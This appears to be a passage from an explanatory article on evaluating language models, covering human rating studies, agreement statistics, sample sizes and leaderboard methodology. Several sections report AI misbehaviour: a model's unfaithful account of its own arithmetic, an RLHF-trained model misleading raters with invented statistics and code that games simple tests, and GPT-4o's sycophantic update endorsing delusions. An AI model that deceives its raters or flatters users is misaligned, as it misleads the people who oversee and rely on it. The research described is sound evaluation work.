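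The study has serious limits. The researchers found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. They traced the features in a simplified replacement for the model, which can differ from the original. Even a short prompt could take an expert hours to understand, so the method is unsuitable for checking thousands of answers. The study also does not show what share of hallucinations this mechanism causes, or whether larger and newer models work the same way.

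The same study includes another example of an unfaithful explanation. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the total along one path and worked out the final digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools of adding the units and carrying the one.

### Whether opacity makes hallucination worse

Rathkopf argues that hallucination and opacity make each other worse. No design change can eliminate hallucinations, and because nobody can trace a hallucination to a particular operation inside the model, finding an error offers "no direct pathway" to building a more reliable model. Rathkopf uses "hallucination" only for errors that a model produces itself, not for those it repeats from its training data.

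Developers have nevertheless reduced errors indirectly. Current models rarely invent citations on prompts that once produced many, and the best scores on AA-Omniscience have risen sharply. Developers did not need to trace individual errors through the weights to achieve this, because they can change the training, measure again and keep what works. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku also suggests that researchers can sometimes trace an error, at least in part.

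Opacity makes it harder to know whether a fix has removed the cause of an error or only corrected the cases that developers tested. For example, current models mostly stand by correct answers in short exchanges, but some still abandon them in longer arguments.

Rathkopf's main argument is that a process built around a model can be reliable even if the model hallucinates and nobody understands its workings. The paper does not conclude that people should avoid opaque models. One example of such a model is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules. It sometimes predicts a compact shape for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape.

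AlphaFold 3 generates many candidate structures and ranks them using error estimates from a part of the network trained to predict errors, along with rules based on chemistry, such as a penalty for overlapping atoms. It also gives each region of the chosen structure a confidence score. Its developers checked these scores on proteins outside the training data and found that low scores identified regions without a fixed shape. A biologist can use the scores without knowing why the model invented a particular shape.

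The other example is SEEDS, a weather model that typically produces 512 possible forecasts at a time. If, hypothetically, 26 of them (about 5%) were physically impossible, they could change the estimated chance of rain by only about five percentage points, even if all were wrong in the same direction. Rathkopf adds that the forecasts need checking against past weather before anyone can treat their frequencies as probabilities.

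Neither solution transfers easily to a chatbot. SEEDS tolerates hallucinations if they are not too common and tend not to occur together, but a language model can repeat the same error in all ten of its answers. AlphaFold 3's ranking relies on well-established chemistry. People can similarly check the software packages a chatbot names against public registries, and the drug doses it recommends against an official list, but they have no such standard for advice on whether to close a hospital ward. Rathkopf accepts that a reliable process may be impossible where people lack solid independent knowledge of the subject.

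According to Rathkopf, a good record in past tests is also not enough without some reason to think that future conditions will resemble those of the tests. For customers of commercial models, the information that providers withhold is therefore a more immediate problem than the computation that nobody understands. A hospital can reasonably rely on a chatbot it does not understand if it has tested the chatbot well and checks the doses. But if the provider replaces the model without notice, the hospital's test results may no longer apply to the system its patients are using.

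## Running a human rating study

Testing a model requires a way to decide whether each answer is right. Testers can check a registry to see whether a software package exists, but they usually need people to judge whether advice to a patient was clear, complete and safe.

Suppose the hospital wants to know how often its chatbot gives patients unsafe advice before an operation. It draws a random sample of real requests and saves the chatbot's answers. It then has to write a question for the raters, choose the raters, hide which model wrote each answer, shuffle the answers, have at least two people rate each one, measure how well the raters agree, and resolve their disagreements.

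### Writing the question

"Is this a good answer?" is a poor question, because one rater will judge the tone and another the facts. "Could a patient who follows this advice come to harm?" is better, but raters still need to know whether a missing warning counts as harmful. Researchers have no common vocabulary for quality. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (2020) found more than 200 terms for aspects of it in the studies it reviewed. The hospital should write a page of instructions with scored examples, including borderline ones, and test it on about 20 answers before the study begins. Only about half of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read in full included guidelines for raters.

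Raters may not use the points on a scale in the same way, so a scale with more points may give less information than it seems to. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), five people judged 73 answers for sycophancy. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement explained below, was 0.58 for a yes/no verdict and 0.21 for a severity score from 1 to 5. This is only an illustration, since one rater was the paper's author and three were the author's relatives. Ordinary kappa also treats a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement, which lowers it on longer scales.

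### Scores, pairwise choices and rubrics

| Design | The rater's task | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Decide whether the answer is acceptable | Estimating an error rate | Ignores how bad an error is |
| Score | Give the answer a number, such as 1 to 5 | Measuring degrees of quality | Some raters are stricter than others |
| Pairwise choice | Pick the better of two answers | Choosing between models | Both answers may be unsafe |
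| Rubric | Check the answer against a list of criteria | Long answers with several requirements | The list may omit something important |

Mei and colleagues found no dominant design. Pass/fail judgements appeared in 26% of the papers, while pairwise choices and two kinds of score each appeared in 21% or 22%.

Asking raters to choose between two answers reduces the effect of differences in their strictness, because each rater applies the same standard to both. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), three people judged each pair of outputs, with ties allowed, and a majority vote decided the result. The work grows quickly with the number of models, since ten models make 45 pairs.

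A rubric splits one large judgement into several small ones. For example, an answer about fasting might earn 8 points for the right number of hours and 5 for telling patients with diabetes to ask about insulin, and lose 6 for an invented phone number. An answer with the right hours, no insulin advice and an invented phone number would get 2 of 13 points, or 15%. The weights are a value judgement, so the hospital should set them before it sees any answers.

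Pass or fail ratings suit the hospital's question. If the hospital later has to decide between two chatbots that are both safe enough, it can switch to pairwise choices.

### Choosing raters and assigning answers

Raters need to know enough to spot the errors. Members of the public can judge whether an answer about insulin is easy to follow, but probably not whether its advice is right. Raters should also have no stake in the result. Of the papers that described their raters, half used experts in the subject, 31% used students and 13% used their own authors.

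The hospital should remove model names and any formatting that identifies the model. It should also show each rater the answers in a different random order, because people tire and tend to compare an answer with the one they have just read. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) randomised the order for this reason. In a pairwise study, each model should appear equally often on the left and on the right.

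At least two people should rate each answer without seeing each other's ratings. In *RAVEL* (2026), each rater scored all nine models' texts for a given assignment, so a rater's strictness affected every model. A second rater then scored the same texts. The 36 raters were writing experts and earned $10 per set of nine texts.

A rating study should record who gave each rating. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used 350 conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people, to simulate a comparison between a model that matched the human ratings and a copy with 30% of its responses altered at random. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when they ignored who had given each rating and 0.045 when they accounted for it. For social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, accounting for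 the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Twenty ratings from one person carry less information than 20 from different people, because one unusually strict person affects a whole batch.

A fixed budget is better spent on more answers when estimating an error rate, and on more raters per answer when studying how opinions differ. Pandita and colleagues argue that the usual three to five raters are often too few. On the safety conversations, measures that compare the whole spread of opinion worked best with 40 to 100 raters per item. But on the social media comments, the cheapest way to detect a difference in accuracy used a single rating per comment. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes a test of cited answers in which judges checked only the first source cited in each sentence, so that the budget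 would cover more topics.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two nurses each rate the same 100 answers, with these invented results:

| | Nurse B passes | Nurse B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Nurse A passes** | 85 | 5 |
| **Nurse A fails** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 answers out of 100. But each nurse passes 90% of the answers, so they would often agree even if they picked verdicts at random in those proportions. Both would pass an answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which makes 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters actually achieve:

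κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa depends on how common failures are. If the nurses had both passed 45 answers, both failed 45 and disagreed on ten, they would still agree on 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. A hospital with a good chatbot will therefore tend to get a low kappa even from careful raters. It should publish the full table of counts, which shows how often the raters agreed on failures. In the original example, at least one nurse failed 15 answers, but both failed only five of them.

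Cohen's kappa works for two raters who choose between categories. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a fixed number of raters per answer. Krippendorff's alpha is the better choice when some ratings are missing, when the number of raters varies between answers, or when the size of a disagreement matters:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For scores from 1 to 5, alpha can weight each disagreement by the square of the difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. For the two nurses' pass/fail verdicts, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

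High agreement does not prove that the raters are right. If a confident or flattering style misleads them in the same way, they will agree on the wrong verdict.

### Settling disputes

The error rate from the two nurses' ratings depends on how the hospital counts the ten split answers. It is 5% if both nurses must fail an answer for it to count as a failure, and 15% if one is enough. The hospital should choose the rule before the rating starts. A cautious hospital would count an answer as a failure if either nurse failed it, until a specialist had reviewed it.

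Only about 30% of the papers in Mei and colleagues' sample described how they resolved disagreements. Majority vote was the most common method (38% of those papers), followed by averaging (24%) and discussion until the raters agreed (17%). Discussion can uncover a fact that one rater missed, but the raters may also just defer to a senior doctor. The hospital should save the original verdicts and calculate agreement from them, because agreement reached through discussion doesn't show that the raters' independent judgments matched.

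### Physician agreement in HealthBench

Experts often disagree, even with clear criteria. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, scores answers to health questions against rubrics written by physicians. To check the grading, physicians also judged whether specific answers met specific criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Nearly all cases were judged by two physicians each, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

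The physicians in HealthBench marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 65%. The observed agreement of nearly 78% therefore corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.37. This estimate is rough because it pools 34 criteria that differ in difficulty. HealthBench reports a range of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians. Since raw agreement across all cases is higher, that range probably comes from a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight.

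Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out information, such as a hypothetical parent's question about a fever that doesn't give the child's age. The data do not support medical uncertainty as an explanation for disagreement, since physicians split on 13.4% of cases with genuine medical uncertainty and 13.2% of cases with none. A hospital can reduce disagreement over unclear questions by giving raters the missing details or telling them what to assume.

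Supplying missing information is unlikely to reduce disagreement much, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Replacing strict or lenient physicians would help even less. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate of split cases by 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation was specific to individual cases, for reasons the study could not identify.

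Some of the disagreement between raters may arise because individual raters are inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how large this effect is in HealthBench. The hospital can measure it in its own study with little extra work by mixing some answers each rater has already judged into their pile a few weeks later.

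### Sample size and cost

The number of answers needed depends on the error rate and on how precisely the hospital wants to know it. For an expected error rate p and a margin m, a 95% confidence interval requires about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Measuring a 1% error rate to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, requires about 1,520 answers (3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005²). If three raters each spend six minutes on every answer, the study takes 1,520 × 3 × 6 = 27,360 minutes, or 456 hours, of rater time.

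| Expected error rate | Margin | Answers | Hours of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±3 points | 380 | 115 |
| 1% | ±0.5 points | 1,520 | 456 |
| 1% | ±0.25 points | 6,090 | 1,826 |
| 0.1% | ±0.05 points | 15,350 | 4,605 |

Rating for 456 hours costs about $7,300 at $16 an hour, the rate paid to online raters in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*. With physicians at an assumed $150 an hour, the same work costs about $68,000.

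Simpler judgements take far less time. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students compared models' answers with known correct ones, and together they produced 10,800 ratings in about six hours each, or about six seconds per rating. At that speed, the hospital's ratings would have taken less than eight hours instead of 456. Anyone who says that human rating is too expensive should therefore state what the raters have to do.

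Using one rater instead of three would save two thirds of the time, but when errors are rare, one rater's mistakes can badly distort the result. If the true error rate is 1% and a rater wrongly fails 1% of the safe answers, the measured rate is nearly double the true one. A majority of three raters who make such mistakes independently would wrongly fail only about 0.03% of the safe answers. As a compromise, one person can read everything while two others check the answers that person failed, plus a random 200 of those that passed. This takes about 200 hours and removes most false alarms. However, even if all 200 are safe, up to 1.5% of all the passed answers could still be unsafe, which is more than the rate the hospital set out to measure.

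If the provider changes the model every month, three raters who each work 35 hours a week would finish the 456 hours of work in a little over four weeks, about when the model is replaced. Thirty raters could finish in two or three days, so a study can keep up if it has the money to hire them. Repeating the study every month would take 5,472 hours a year and cost about $88,000 for online raters or $820,000 for physicians.

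Even then, the monthly studies would miss many changes. Each result has a margin of half a percentage point, so the difference between two months has a margin of about 0.7 points. If the error rate rose from 1% to 1.5%, a comparison of two separate samples would show a significant rise only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 7,700 answers a month, or 2,300 hours of rating. Giving both versions the same requests helps, but human rating is still a poor way to watch for small monthly changes in a rare error. It works much better for checking a large change, or for measuring a system that stays the same for a year.

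### Small samples and samples without errors

The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If the hospital finds no errors, p is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the true error rate is certain to be zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that the formula also does badly in less extreme cases. In simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

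When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of answers gives the approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate. The bound is 0.1% for 3,000 answers without a serious error, as in the earlier example, and about 1% for 300 answers without an error. A hospital that reports "no unsafe answers in 300" therefore has not ruled out a rate of about one unsafe answer in 100.

For other yes/no results, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

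[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 15 errors in 1,520 answers, the Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 0.6% to 1.6%, while the usual formula gives 0.5% to 1.5%. The difference is larger in small samples. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier finds 88% of 30 known cases. The usual formula gives an interval of 76.3% to 99.6%, and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for yes/no results.

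All these intervals cover only random sampling error, not errors from raters who misread the instructions or share a mistaken belief.

### Repeating published studies

A sound rating study should give similar results when other people repeat it. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) examined how many published studies could be repeated. They took papers from 2018 to 2022 and excluded those whose studies would be expensive to repeat or need rare experts. Only about 5% of the remaining papers included enough information to repeat the study. Emailing authors up to three times raised the figure to about 20%. When they examined those studies in detail, they also found reporting mistakes, software errors, and experimenters who had intervened by hand while a study was running.

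*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest results, from eight repetitions of six experiments. Its main measure is a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples. When an experiment has been repeated once, this almost equals the gap between the two scores, measured on a scale that starts at zero, as a percentage of their average. The researchers call values up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor.

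| Raters' task | Raters in each repetition | Variation | System rankings that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best and worst of four summaries for informativeness | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Pick the output closer in meaning to the input | 120 | 4.1 | 6 of 6, in both repetitions |
| Score readability from 1 to 5 | 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Score preserved meaning from 0 to 100 | 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Rank two summaries for overall quality | 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1 in one repetition, 0 of 1 in the other |
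| Say whether a scientific definition contains errors | 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

In the last experiment, the two original raters agreed that 16%, 33% and 67% of three systems' definitions contained errors. The two new raters agreed on 57%, 51% and 54%. A study using either pair alone would have presented its figures as measurements of the systems. Language models given the same task came closer to the original figures, so the second pair may have been unusual, but two raters per study are too few to tell which pair was.

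The readability study's result is more encouraging, because the three scores stayed in the same order even though all of them fell, one from 4.71 to 3.85. A hospital that hires new raters each year should therefore mix some of last year's answers into the new batch and see how the new raters score them, rather than compare the two years' average scores directly.

Variation was good in 8 of the 26 sets of results that the project collected from 2023 to 2025, medium in 13 and poor in 5. Studies with more raters tended to have more repeatable results, and 13 of the 14 with at least seven raters had a variation below 23. Relative judgements varied somewhat less than direct scores, with averages of 16.4 and 23.1, and seven of the eight lowest variations in the researchers' comparison came from scales with at most three options. The two worst results came from studies that asked people to count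 things, such as repetitions or contradicted facts. These patterns come from a small and varied collection rather than a controlled experiment, and studies with many raters also tended to set simpler tasks.

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) addresses poor documentation with a template for recording a study's design. *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems* (Thomson and Belz, 2024) proposes letting software run as much of the procedure as possible, since many mistakes come from doing it by hand. Replacing raters with automatic metrics would not necessarily help. In *Common flaws in NLP evaluation experiments*, Reiter (2024) suspects that experiments with metrics may be just as flawed, and blames a research culture that puts too little weight on careful work.

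### Disagreement as information

Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that much of the disagreement between raters is not error. When people disagree about whether a comment is toxic, each may be giving an honest and defensible answer. A majority vote then discards the fact that reasonable people differ on the question. Plank cites a study of whether one sentence follows from another, which found plausible disagreement in at least 20% of the items.

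Unanimous agreement is also hard to reach. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about 25% of turns. Even if five raters independently answered a yes/no question and each had an 80% chance of giving the more common answer, all five would agree only about a third of the time.

The objection applies more to some questions than to others. If two nurses disagree about the maximum dose of a drug, one of them is probably wrong, and they can look up the answer. But if they disagree about whether a chatbot should mention a rare but frightening risk, they may value reassurance and full disclosure differently. Settling this second kind of disagreement by majority vote would make a choice about hospital policy look like a measurement.

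Plank asks researchers to publish every rater's verdict, with information about the raters and how they worked. The hospital can do the same on a small scale:

- Keep each verdict with an anonymous code for the rater and a one-line reason.
- Offer "cannot tell from the information given" as an answer, so that missing information does not look like a difference of opinion.
- Report the split as well as the final rate, for example "94% passed by everyone, 1% failed by everyone, 5% disputed".
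- Compare verdicts between groups, such as nurses and patients, since a majority of one group can hide a consistent objection from the other.

Researchers can also score a model against the full distribution of raters' verdicts. Suppose six of ten raters call a complaint to the hospital hostile and four do not. One model gives "hostile" a probability of 60% and another gives it 99%. Both are correct when scored against the majority verdict. Cross-entropy multiplies each verdict's share of the raters by the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that verdict, then adds up the results. The first model's penalty is 0.67 and the second's is 1.85, because the second treats a disputed case as nearly certain.

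This method works only if the spread reflects real differences of opinion. If two of the four dissenters had pressed the wrong button, the ideal probability would be 80%, but the scoring would still reward a model for reproducing their slips. Plank accepts that separating errors from genuine variation is an unsolved problem. The raters' reasons and the repeated answers help, because a rater who gives the same verdict twice and can explain it has probably not made a slip.

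## Recognising the systematic errors of human raters

A study with clear instructions and several raters can still give the wrong result if the raters all make the same mistake. Suppose each rater has a 30% chance of overlooking an error in an answer. If the raters' mistakes are independent, a majority of three will overlook it 22% of the time, and a majority of 25 only about 2% of the time. Now suppose the answer is so convincing that 70% of raters would overlook the error. A majority of three then overlooks it 78% of the time, and a majority of 25 does so 98% of the time. In this case, adding raters makes the wrong verdict more likely, and a high kappa doesn't reveal the problem because it measures only how much the raters agree.

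When developers train a model on human ratings, errors that most raters share do more harm than random ones. Random errors mostly cancel out, but the model can learn to exploit a shared weakness.

### Confident wording and first impressions

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident wording hides factual errors. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that changed the tone. One instruction asked for cautious answers, as if the model did not know the topic, and another asked for authoritative and persuasive ones. Crowd workers then marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. These are the results without refusals:

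| Wording | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. Anyone who relied on the crowd workers would have concluded that the assertive answers were the most accurate, when they were probably the least. The researchers' rates are rough because their sample had only about 60 answers for each wording. The gap for cautious answers could be chance, but the other two gaps are too large for that.

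The usual quality checks would not have revealed the problem. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, crowd workers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a measure similar to kappa. They were also paying attention. When the researchers slipped in an answer to a different question, the workers gave it the lower rating more than 97% of the time.

Crowd workers rightly marked those misplaced answers down for irrelevance, but they also marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction, which don't depend on the question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that this further bias arises because people form a general impression first and let it influence every other rating.

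Lack of time probably contributed. The crowd workers were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but were paid £0.60 per pair of answers. At the reported median of just over £13 an hour, that is less than three minutes to check two answers for several kinds of error. Raters in a hurry will mostly catch errors they can see without looking anything up. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

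### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In the experiment on wording, the researchers chose the tone. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a model learns to mislead raters without any such instruction, simply from reinforcement learning on human feedback. They used two tasks in which they knew the correct result:

- In the reading task, raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They saw the model's choice, its argument for that choice and the passage.
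- In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

The raters were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python. They earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they approved the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

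| Task | Source of the reward in training | Wrong answers approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | People's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Votes on a public leaderboard | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests for each program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased the share of correct answers, but overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that the model had improved. In the first row, the raters' total error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

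The raters did not put in less effort. They used the full three minutes in the reading task both times, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the raters could not read the whole text and had to rely partly on the model's argument.

After training, the model's arguments contained fewer contradictions and cited more plausible evidence, some of it made up. It once supported a wrong answer about scientific publishing with invented economic statistics, and a rater gave those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that raters look for first. One program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's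 attempt.

The faulty reward seems to be the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actual correctness instead, it became more accurate and misled raters far less.

The percentages should not be applied to current assistants, because the models had only about 7 billion weights and developers now use many rewards at once. The programming reward also looks crude, although its correlation with raters' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63). More capable models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but their arguments for the remaining ones are probably also more convincing.

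### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened before and after the release.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory and recent data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Before release, the company ran its automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users who had the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it.

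Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They mostly worried about its tone and style, and did not specifically report sycophancy. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy either. The company chose to rely on its favourable measurements over the testers' unease.

Users soon complained. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

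*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company's fuller account of 2 May added that the changes had looked beneficial individually but together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so the thumbs-up reward is a likely but unproven cause.

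The comparison with users was badly suited to catching sycophancy because, like the new reward, it measured whether people liked the answers. A model that had learned to please users would likely do well on both. The automated tests missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy.

OpenAI now says that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a release even when user comparisons look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy. These changes are sensible, but the episode does not show how far to trust expert testers in general, because the company did not say how often testers had felt similar unease about updates that turned out fine.

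### Trust in flattering advice

Users may prefer flattering replies even when the advice in them is bad. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, March 2026). In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done, and the other disapproved.

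Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, reported 6% to 9% more trust in the model and were 13% more willing to use it again. But the endorsing replies made them more certain that they had been right (by 25% in the live conversations) and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Some participants described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair".

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much. Labelling a reply as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to reduce the influence of flattery.

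The study has no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. It compares flattery with criticism, so the advantage of flattery over a tactful, balanced answer may be smaller than the reported one. All participants were in the United States, and norms about criticism differ between countries.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, gave such endorsement. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had decided that the writer was. The models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of these cases, though newer models may do better. The comparison suggests that a study of advice should not rely only on ratings from the person who receives it, since outsiders could see a fault that the writer had not.

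### Public votes and corrections for style

The best-known collection of user judgements is Arena, a public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Visitors ask whatever they like, so the questions stay fresh and varied. But nobody checks whether the voters know the subject or have looked anything up.

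Counting wins would be unfair to models that faced strong opponents. The leaderboard instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating R and chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes. On the scale familiar from chess, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the votes, excluding ties. Ratings can be used to compare two models that voters have never compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models connect them. The method assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A will tend to beat C.

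A model can gain rating points by writing long answers with many headings and bullet points. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, therefore added style to the calculation. For length, they used

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The formula divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) but more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33). The calculation treats headings, bold text and lists in much the same way. It then estimates how much each feature helps an answer win votes and removes that advantage from the ratings.

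Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

Subtracting the effect of length can penalise real quality, because a longer answer may be better for explaining its reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomised experiments to settle it. The correction also does nothing about a short, plain answer that is confidently wrong, since it uses only features of style, not factual accuracy.

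Surge AI, which supplies human ratings and so has a commercial interest in the question, examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer had made up a line of Dorothy's from *The Wizard of Oz*. Voters and checkers would have disagreed about half the time if both had picked winners by tossing coins, so this is a strong claim that needs confirmation from someone without a competing product.

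### The dispute over private testing

Developers can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions on the leaderboard and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Picking the highest of many scores exaggerates a model's strength, because that score usually reflects luck as well as quality.

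To demonstrate this, the researchers secretly entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection that a company can keep the luckier score. The interval for each copy was roughly ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With 27 identical copies and errors of that size, the best score would be about 22 points too high on average.

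Arena estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and notes that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. Both figures are plausible, because chance affects scores less as votes accumulate. Even 11 points can matter when models are close. On the November 2026 leaderboard, 11 points separate third place from tenth.

The operators also said that any company could test privately and that their policy had been public since March 2024. They promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. This would remove most of the effect of luck on the score. Willison was disappointed that their first response had not addressed selective publication.

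Companies also learn what voters like from private testing, and new votes do not remove this effect. The operators consider it a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but whether it is a benefit depends on what voters reward. If voters prefer a confident tone, a company that picks the winner of 27 versions will tend to pick a confident one, and its score will stay high however many new people vote.

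Training on the leaderboard's data raises the same concern. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more of this data, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the leaderboard, but they saw little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and a model as judge, so the result does not measure how much the model would gain among human voters.

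Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, and the ranking's operators depend on people trusting it.

### Voting ranks and factual scores

A high voting rank does not guarantee a high factual score. The table combines Arena's ranking for general text requests with results on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of expert knowledge. The hallucination rate is again the share of non-correct responses that were wrong.

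| Model | Date of the ranking | Voting rank | Factual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 22 November 2026 | 1st (1,527 points) | Joint lowest hallucination rate, 4% |
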